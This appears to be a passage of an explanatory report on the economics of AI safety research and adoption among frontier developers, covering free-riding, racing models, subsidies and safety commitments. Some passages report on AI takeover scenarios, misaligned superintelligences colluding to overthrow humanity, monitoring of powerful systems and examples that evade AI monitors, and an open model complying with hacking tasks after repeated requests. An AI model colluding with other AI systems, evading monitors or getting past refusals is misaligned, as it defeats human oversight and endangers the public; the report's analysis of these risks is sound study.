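The basic model predicts that each developer will leave safety research to the others. But *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) notes that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety. A model that does what its users intend is a better product, as the success of RLHF showed. More recently, OpenAI has held talks about buying or partnering with the interpretability company Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

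Private profit reduces free-riding because only those who do the research receive it. In the earlier example, five producers decide at once, each with a gain of 8 and an F of 6, and the chance that nobody pays is about 70%. If doing the research also brings a producer commercial gains of 3, the net cost falls to 3, and the chance that nobody pays drops to (3/8)^(5/4), or about 29%. With commercial gains above 6, every producer would do the research whatever the others did.

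Those gains come mainly from problems that customers notice. A company loses sales if its model ignores instructions, but it may lose none if its model would help someone cause a rare catastrophe. Public money adds little when it funds work that companies would do anyway, so Guest and colleagues advise governments and other public-interest institutions to support, in particular, alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

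The UK government's AI Security Institute runs one of the main public funds, the Alignment Project. The government launched it in summer 2025 with £15 million, and Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic offered researchers computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other backers include Microsoft, the Canadian and Australian governments' safety institutes, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences.

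The first round gave 60 projects in eight countries an average of about £450,000 each. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, so the fund accepted roughly one in thirteen. Some of the rejected projects would not have been worth their cost, but a shortage of ideas doesn't seem to be limiting the research.

Other funding is harder to add up. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, planned in early 2025 to award about $40 million for technical safety research within five months. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety alone. Google DeepMind spent £1.3 billion on all its work in 2024, excluding most of the computing costs of its Gemini models, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The Alignment Project's first round comes to about 2% of that. A small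 share of a developer's budget could therefore exceed the public fund, but outsiders can't tell how much safety spending goes to problems that customers never see.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the fund is some evidence against pure free-riding, since both are helping outside researchers whose results rivals may use. But the sums are small for companies of their size, and each may gain goodwill or useful contacts. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, also argued for such support in the UK government's announcement, saying that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. When any one attempt may fail, a fund can pay for attempts that would benefit the group but that no single producer would make.

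### Why a discoverer may hold back

Whoever discovers an AI safety technique may gain by keeping it to themselves, because the same research often makes models both safer and more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better tools for interpreting a model can help its developer supervise it and build a stronger one.

The problem is smaller for some kinds of work. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can largely separate tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms from gains in capability. They think this separation is much harder for alignment research, improvements in reliability, and methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check. The second group includes many of the discoveries that a best-shot strategy would aim for, so developers may be especially reluctant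 to publish the research that others need most.

Governments may also keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI that aren't competing for such a lead could do the research and share it, but they add that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing with one another.

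A duty to publish could discourage research. Suppose exclusive use of a technique is worth 9 to the producer that discovers it, full adoption is worth 8 to that producer, and F is 8.5. The producer will do the research if it can keep the result to itself, but not if it must share it. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the other producers lose nothing when the research isn't done, since a secret technique would not have protected them. They do lose something if safety improves with each developer that uses the technique. In that case, a short period of exclusive use before publication might preserve enough of the incentive to do the research.

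There is little direct evidence about how often developers withhold safety findings. No well-documented case of a frontier developer suppressing one seems to have emerged, but successful secrecy would leave few traces. Some published research could have been tempting to keep secret. Anthropic has released a method for confining dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, which a developer can switch on or off. This could let a developer keep a useful skill that Moonshot partly gave up when it filtered its training data. Anthropic also released a collection of examples that exploit the blind spots of AI monitoring systems. Such examples help developers repair their monitors but could also help someone evade those monitors, so discoverers can have a reason for secrecy other than profit.

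Blomquist and colleagues propose addressing both kinds of secrecy through trusted intermediaries, or through rules for disclosing a method's main principles while protecting sensitive details. Developers could also share findings directly with each other. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Critics suspected ulterior motives, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

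The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports legal experts' views on whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators. Exchanging a safety technique restricts competition less than agreeing on release dates, so it should be easier to defend. But a private exchange among three large companies would leave every other developer without the technique.

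## Must every AI developer adopt?

A safety technique that only three companies use might protect everyone or no one. It depends on how the safety of different developers' systems combines, and so far we have assumed the weakest-link rule. According to de Neufville's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the difficulty of cooperating on AI depends partly on whether the result hinges on one actor or on many. The argument for the weakest-link rule is:

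1. One unsafe frontier system can harm everyone.
2. Safe systems elsewhere cannot prevent that harm.
3. The least safe developer therefore sets the level of safety for the whole world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the first premise most starkly in a 2025 book about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. They claim that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). AI Safety Fundamentals, an educational programme, more cautiously suggests that a minority of influential decision makers, perhaps just one with good intentions, may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

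In support of the second premise, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, others might still deploy dangerous ones. But the argument also requires showing that OpenAI's safe systems could not stop the dangerous ones from doing harm.

### Which rule fits which harm

Suppose a developer loses control of a very capable system, which then acts against people's interests everywhere. The weakest-link rule fits this case only approximately, because the total risk depends most on the least careful developer but also on all the others. If four developers each run a 1% risk of such a disaster, a fifth runs a 10% risk, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9, or 13.5%. It would fall to 4.9% if the fifth developer became as careful as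 the others, but only to 10% if the other four eliminated their own risks.

The fifth developer matters most because it has the most risk to remove. Cutting one percentage point from a developer's risk lowers the total risk by roughly the same amount whichever developer it is, so the total is almost the sum of the individual risks. Five developers that each run a 3% risk would together create a 14.1% risk, slightly more than in the first case, even though none is less careful than the others.

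The weakest-link rule becomes exact if the failures have a common cause. Suppose the fifth system fails whenever any of the other four does. The chance of at least one disaster is then 10%, the fifth developer's own risk, and the other four developers would not lower that chance by taking more care.

Misuse fits the weakest-link rule better, because an attacker can choose the least protected model, as in the comparison of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's hacking scores. But a model that isn't capable enough for the attack, such as one that cannot plan a break-in, adds little danger however few safeguards it has.

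In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two capable open-weight models and found that safeguards rarely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked a few more times. Lower prices could also attract attackers to open models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got no further in the attack.

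Ordinary failures, such as giving false answers or encouraging a user's delusions, mainly hurt the developer's own users. The total harm is a sum across developers, weighted by their number of users, so a small careless company may do less damage than a large, fairly careful one. Users can also protect themselves by switching to a safer product, much as Brooks's islander could build a dyke round their own plot.

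A developer can help its users avoid these failures by adopting a technique alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Where an incident harmed a developer's own users, that developer did not need its rivals to adopt the methods first.

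### Can safe systems contain an unsafe one?

An unsafe system would have to compete with everyone else's systems. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examined the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much. If this is right and careful developers hold 80% of the world's AI resources, they should be able to keep about 80% of the influence. The careless developer's system could still do damage but could not easily take over.

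Kraus argues that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could be billions of other highly capable AI agents, and their alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent most of them from colluding with it. Kraus also suggests that cheap, fast models could continuously read a more powerful system's messages and memories for signs of malice.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for defence in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. He reasoned that if the strongest AI could turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

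Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack by preparing for it. But he feared that defenders six months behind the leader would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, since building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. He concluded that we should be much happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment.

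If Buterin and Davidson are right, safety requires enough good defenders, and one developer's refusal to adopt a technique need not cause a catastrophe. Adoption would then be a weaker-link good, or would only need to reach a threshold.

The main reply is that defenders must guard every opening, because an attacker needs only one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states this as a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one area and winning there is enough for a takeover. Safeguards in the same area can make up for one another's gaps, so three independent ones that each stop 80% of attacks let through only 0.8%. But if defenders must hold five separate areas and have a 95% chance of holding each, their chance of holding all five is only 77%. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, although it calls its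 ratings speculative.

Defenders must also obey the law. A private security company may have few rights to act outside its clients' servers, and police usually have to wait for a crime within their own territory, whereas an unsafe system can break into computers and hire people with stolen money. According to the essay, defenders have advantages too, including public trust and help from the authorities, but nobody knows which side's advantages would matter more.

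A defence that could be built may also not exist when people need it. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. Kokotajlo thought the odds would be better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making a system safe would delay a company by more than three months.

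The defenders may also share the attacker's flaws. Another researcher, Abram Demski, pointed out that even hundreds of leading companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If those methods produce misaligned systems, adding more companies doesn't add independent defenders. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Wei Dai had raised a different objection to Christiano's assumption, which was that an AI that defers to its users may inherit their mistakes, including their failure to understand an opponent's more complex strategies.

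The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, where attackers have already beaten defenders who knew the remedy. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 found that GLM-5.3, a later Zhipu model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Yet AISI also sees an opportunity for defenders, because they can use the best closed models for several months before open-weight models catch up. A software company that finds a flaw can often fix it within that time, but fitting air filters in most of the world's buildings would take far longer. Containment is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for engineered diseases, where the weakest-link rule is still the safer assumption.

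### Five developers under three rules

Suppose five developers have safety levels of 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Under the threshold rule, safe systems can contain an unsafe one if at least four developers are at level 8 or above.

| Rule | Result now | If the last developer rises from 2 to 8 | If a developer at 8 falls to 5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
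| Threshold of four | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |

Under the minimum rule, a government should concentrate on the developer with the lowest level, by paying it to adopt, imposing a legal standard or stopping it from building the system. Raising the other four to 10 would not change the result. Under the mean rule, the government should seek the cheapest improvements, whoever makes them, because raising any developer by one level raises the result by 0.2.

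With a threshold of four, the priority is to keep the four careful developers from cutting corners. The fifth would be useful as a reserve: if it had already reached 8, another developer could fall to 5 without doing harm. Blomquist and colleagues class basic safety capabilities as weakest-link, but they also warn that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states. That warning is especially important under a threshold because the leaders provide most of the protection.

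The threshold also makes discovery more likely in the two-stage game. A producer that expects each of the other four to adopt with probability 0.9 has a π of 0.66 under the weakest-link rule, which is below the 0.8 it needs to pay an F of 6. If four adopters are enough, it needs only three of the others to join it. The probability of that is

0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.95

so it will pay for the research.

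But a threshold also brings back free-riding because, as in the weaker-link games, confidence that the others will adopt can discourage a producer from adopting. With B at 10 and c at 2, adopting is worthwhile only if there is at least a 20% chance that exactly three of the others adopt, since one more adopter makes the difference only in that case. If a producer expects each of the others to adopt with probability 0.9, that chance is 29%, so it adopts. If it expects a probability of 0.95, the chance falls to 17%, so it does better to refuse.

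### Who counts as a producer?

These calculations use five producers, but the right number for AI depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to count. Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which are available only through the company's own service. There are more open-weight developers, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as examples. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

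Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days between each open-weight release and the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Release of weights | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
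| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These five releases show no steady trend. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates of the gap are longer than Moonshot's three months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla estimates a gap of about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen, which would make open models look closer to the frontier on public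 tests than they are.

For misuse, the gap in hacking ability is more relevant than the gap in general scores. AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months for the models it tested in 2026, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3. All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

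If a producer must be within about three months of the best public models, about five developers qualify: the four closed developers and Moonshot. Extending the limit to seven months adds Amazon, Zhipu and perhaps DeepSeek, for a total of about eight. The five-producer example is therefore a reasonable model of the frontier in late 2026, if only the original developers count.

### Everyone who can change the model

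After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can alter the model and so become a producer. AISI explains that users can remove safeguards and share copies, while the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users can often reverse that training easily.

How well a safety technique protects an open-weight model depends on whether the technique survives later changes. The data filter in *Deep Ignorance* largely survived them, but monitoring stops working as soon as someone runs a copy of the model on their own computers. Two developers can therefore each adopt a technique that works on their own systems but protect the public to very different degrees.

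If everyone who modifies a model counts as a developer, universal adoption is unlikely. Suppose 1,000 people each modify a model, and each independently keeps the safeguards with probability 0.999. The chance that they all do is 37%. Most people who remove the safeguards will never try to cause serious harm, but one who does may be enough to cause it. Persuading the original developer to use safeguards that last, or to withhold the weights, is more practical than asking everyone who downloads the model to promise to keep the safeguards.

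Governments can at least regulate businesses that openly adapt models for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, the creator chooses how safe and capable to make its system, and the specialist then refines it. The two companies share the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand. A weak standard for the specialist alone can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both improve safety and performance compared with no regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Such rules would have less effect on anonymous users, who can ignore them.

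### Why the number may grow

A model's danger depends on what it can do, even after better models overtake it. If models at a certain level of ability can help someone carry out a serious attack, every developer that later reaches that level becomes a producer, so the number of producers can rise even if the frontier never has more than five companies.

AI Safety Fundamentals describes an early example of large language models spreading quickly among developers. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a model of comparable size. Within about six more months, roughly six developers had done so, including some in South Korea and Israel. The models were similar in size but not necessarily in quality.

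More companies have since entered the field. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026. One came from Arcee AI, an American start-up that Raschka had not heard of until then. Not all ten were near the frontier, and some were very small. But as the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls, more companies and governments will be able to afford it.

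Using a capable model is also getting cheaper, which matters because someone who modifies an existing model doesn't have to pay to train one from scratch. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, the average cost was $0.28 with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5.

AI Safety Fundamentals suggests slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, and notes that mergers or joint research projects would leave fewer actors able to cause a disaster alone. Davidson, by contrast, sees the value of rival defenders as a reason not to centralise AI development in one project. Each merger removes a possible weak link if one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster, but it may also remove a defender if safe systems can contain an unsafe one.

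## Will the reluctant AI developer adopt, and who could pay it to?

An AI developer that adopts a costly safety technique may lose customers to rivals that don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to less cautious competitors. So far the adoption cost c has depended only on the technique, but with competition it also depends on what other producers do.

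### Competition as an adoption cost

Let B be 10 and c be 2, as before, and suppose an adopter also loses business worth 9 unless all the other producers adopt. Its expected gain from adopting is

10π − 2 − 9(1 − π) = 19π − 11

The producer therefore adopts only if π is at least 11/19, or about 0.58, instead of 0.2. If the five producers decide independently, it must expect each of the other four to adopt with probability of at least 0.87, instead of 0.67. With F at 6, the π that a lone discoverer needs also rises, from 0.8 to 17/19, or about 0.89.

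The business that adopters lose goes to the producers that refuse. Suppose each refuser takes business worth 2.25 from each adopter. A lone adopter still loses 9 to its four rivals, but a lone refuser now gains 9 from the four adopters. That is more than the 8 it would get from full adoption, so it refuses even if it is certain that the others will adopt. It would also refuse in every other case, because refusing always saves it the cost of 2 and leaves it with 9 more in business than adopting would, while the benefit it gives up is at most 10.

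Competition has then turned a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone can't solve. In this example, that happens when a refuser can take more than 2 from each adopter. Below that, adoption by all five is still an equilibrium, but it requires more assurance than before. For instance, if a refuser takes 1 from each adopter, every producer needs a π of at least 0.6.

How much business a careful developer loses is hard to measure. Moonshot's filter cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score from 90.5% to 81.0%, which is one measure of lost performance. But Constantin's article in The Next Web reports that the previous model had scored only 33%, so customers who upgraded still got a far better tool. Even with the filter, the model led all open-weight models in early December. Test scores don't measure lost sales, though, and customers who wanted the missing skill could turn to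 DeepSeek.

Some safety techniques may not reduce performance at all. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that models perform better when they write out their reasoning, which also makes them easier to oversee. Where a technique does reduce performance, the paper recommends improving the safe design to shrink the difference, and measuring that difference in conditions close to real use.

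### Racing with a small lead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of competition between AI developers in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each developer has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows the developer down, so its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest developer wins, and its s is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

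A developer values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the developer considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives the runner-up a payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is better whenever e × s is greater than Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

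s = Δ/e

or 1, if that is lower. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

Adding developers tends to narrow the capability gap between the first and the second. If capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two developers to 83% with five.

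In this model, a careless developer that loses the race does no harm, because only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another early model, safe developers pay more and move more slowly, but only developers that ignore safety bear the risk. Neither model therefore follows the weakest-link rule. They explain why a developer might refuse a technique, but leave out the harm its refusal does to everyone who adopted it.

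A developer that is behind may also behave differently from the leader. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses a race between two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it uses the technology despite the risk in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. Helping a laggard catch up could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the rivals fear each other's victory.

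### When developers spend safety on speed

Even if every developer adopts a safety improvement, the benefit may be smaller than the two-stage model assumes. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems safer at low cost. All the relevant companies and governments learn of it, yet a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The reason is risk compensation, which means taking more risks because an activity has become safer.

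Here is an invented example. A developer can release a model at one of three levels of performance, and a new technique lowers the risk of disaster at each level:

| Performance | Risk without the technique | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 10% | 3% |
| High | 40% | 10% |

Suppose competition leads the developer to accept any risk up to 10%. It releases the medium model before the discovery and the high one after it. It has adopted the technique in full, but the risk is still 10%, so the part of B that consists of lower risk is zero.

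Risk compensation usually offsets only part of the gain from a safety improvement. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that a safety improvement could raise total risk in the model, but that this is highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the effect in a model of three competing developers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the main scenario they spend half, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%.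 But they would raise the share spent on capability to 61%, which would bring the risk to 66% and undo about a quarter of the improvement.

These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Can rivals slow down together?

A rule that sets the same research share for all three developers has a much larger effect in Gan's model. A share that maximises their joint profits lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. When Gan starts from a risk of 25% instead of 75%, the rule lowers it to 4%.

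The gap comes from how the developers value delay. Under the common rule, they accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least 0.0025, which compensates for receiving profits a month later. A racing developer requires a reduction of about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 again compensates for the later profits, 0.005 arises because the developer ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, and 0.075 compensates for the worse odds of winning the market.

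If only one developer in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve. This is encouraging for a lone adopter, because one developer's restraint would achieve nothing under a strict weakest-link rule. But a voluntary promise by all three would not hold, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma and each would gain by speeding up again.

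*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is similarly pessimistic about the race between the United States and China. It argues that competitors undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They model two companies that can each move at any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

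Whether they race depends on λ, the rate at which disasters occur when capability is ahead of safety. (If the rate rises with the distance, λ is the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.) There are three cases:

| Disaster rate | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; the companies cannot keep pace with safety |
| λ between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
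| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Pacing means moving at the speed of safety research once the companies are level with it. In the first case, both companies earn more by racing than by pacing together, so they resemble unwilling producers. They count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, so racing may still leave the public much worse off. In the middle case, both prefer pacing but may race if each expects the other to, so they resemble doubtful producers.

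With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, two companies that start level with safety are each worth 0.40 times their current rate of profit if both pace, and 0.34 times if both race.

Faster safety research lowers both limits. If g rises to 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With the disaster rate constant at 0.3, the companies can now sustain pacing, which they could not do before. They still use the progress to move faster, because pacing now means moving at 0.8 instead of 0.5. But unlike the developer in the risk-compensation example, they do not exceed the safe speed.

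The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what developers can see and do. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so a developer that cheats faces no response. Fudenberg and Koh's companies observe each other's progress and can start racing if a rival does. That threat protects the agreement only if they notice cheating soon enough. In the example with a constant λ of 0.9, a company does better by cheating if its rival takes more than about 0.6 time units to find out, where one unit is the time a racing company needs to raise its capability by 1.

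Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, so this delay is a practical problem. Outside inspection of internal models would shorten it. Bova and colleagues note that in the 2016 model, by contrast, more knowledge of everyone's position can increase the risk. But developers in that model choose their safety level only once, so they can use the knowledge to cut safety but not to respond if a rival later cheats. For developers that compete for years, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic.

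### What developers have adopted

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, in which each lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will require if it finds them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to withhold models that lack the required safeguards. Anthropic has also proposed that a developer may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without them.

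Such a clause limits how much a careful developer loses to competitors, much like a promise to adopt only if the others do. But if the other four producers use the clause to match the least careful one, that one refusal lowers the standard for all five.

Governments have started to add rules. In August 2025 the European Commission published the first list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the list. California also passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

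*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave seven companies in the summer of 2025 for how well they had prepared for AI that matches or exceeds people. Anthropic received a D, Google DeepMind a D−, and the other five an F, with DeepSeek and Zhipu scoring zero. The grades are more than a year old, and they assess plans rather than the use of any particular technique. If they are a fair guide, even the most careful developer was poorly prepared, so bringing the others up to its level would not have been enough.

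The most recent joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

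The accord raises assurance less than its list of signatories suggests. Companies don't have to publish their audit results, so rivals may not learn who has kept the promise. The accord also leaves each company free to choose its speed. Gan calculates that if every developer raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because they would also race faster. Under a common rule on speed, the same effort would cut the risk to 4%. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord does not cover Moonshot, one of the roughly five developers closest to the frontier.

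So far, developers have mostly adopted procedures such as tests, audits and reports, which are a small burden compared with giving up performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary measures work in the long term. Moonshot's filter is a better test of willingness to make a sacrifice. Moonshot made that sacrifice even though DeepSeek offered a more capable hacking model, which suggests that a developer outside the main agreements may still be willing to make one.

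### Paying a competitor

Competition raises the subsidy needed to persuade a reluctant developer to adopt. In the example where each refuser takes 2.25 from each adopter, a producer with a π of 0.66 needs a subsidy of about 4.4 to adopt, whereas without competition it needed none. If the producer is certain that all the others will adopt, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 is enough.

A rich developer has the most obvious commercial reason to refuse to pay, because the subsidy could help a competitor. Suppose a subsidy of 3 would get the last producer to adopt, which is worth 8 to the payer. If the subsidy also freed engineers or money that the recipient used to take business worth 6 from the payer, the payer would end up 1 worse off. A philanthropy or a government wouldn't lose customers this way. A government also gains from the safety of its whole population, but it may refuse to help a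 foreign company it regards as a rival.

The form of the payment matters because developers can use most resources for either safety or speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies subsidies for computing power. In its model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and a parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises.

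Suppose that performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, and that the same is true of safety at any given level of performance. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

2^(½ − θ/2)

The odds improve by 19% at θ = 0.5 but worsen by 29% at θ = 2. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore makes AI safer only if performance does not undermine safety too much.

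A subsidy for one developer has less obvious effects. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy always makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the recipient is free to be careful. A small one can increase the danger. When θ is fairly high, helping the less productive developer is worse than helping the more productive one, because it brings them closer in productivity and both reduce their safety efforts. Even a developer somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals can be the wrong one to help, because the rivals may respond by reducing their own safety efforts.

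These results come from numerical solutions for selected cases, not general proofs, and they assume that the prize for winning doesn't grow with performance. But they are a good reason not to give laggards computing power without conditions. A payer could instead restrict the computing power to safety tests, or send staff to run the tests and install the technique. The recipient might still move its own staff and computers to other work, so the payer would have to check the recipient's total spending on safety.

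Free methods are harder to divert. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, and put it in the public domain. A later version marks which parts come from California's law. A small developer can adapt this text instead of writing its own. O'Brien and colleagues' data filter is also free. Free methods reduce c, but they don't make up for customers lost to a less careful rival.

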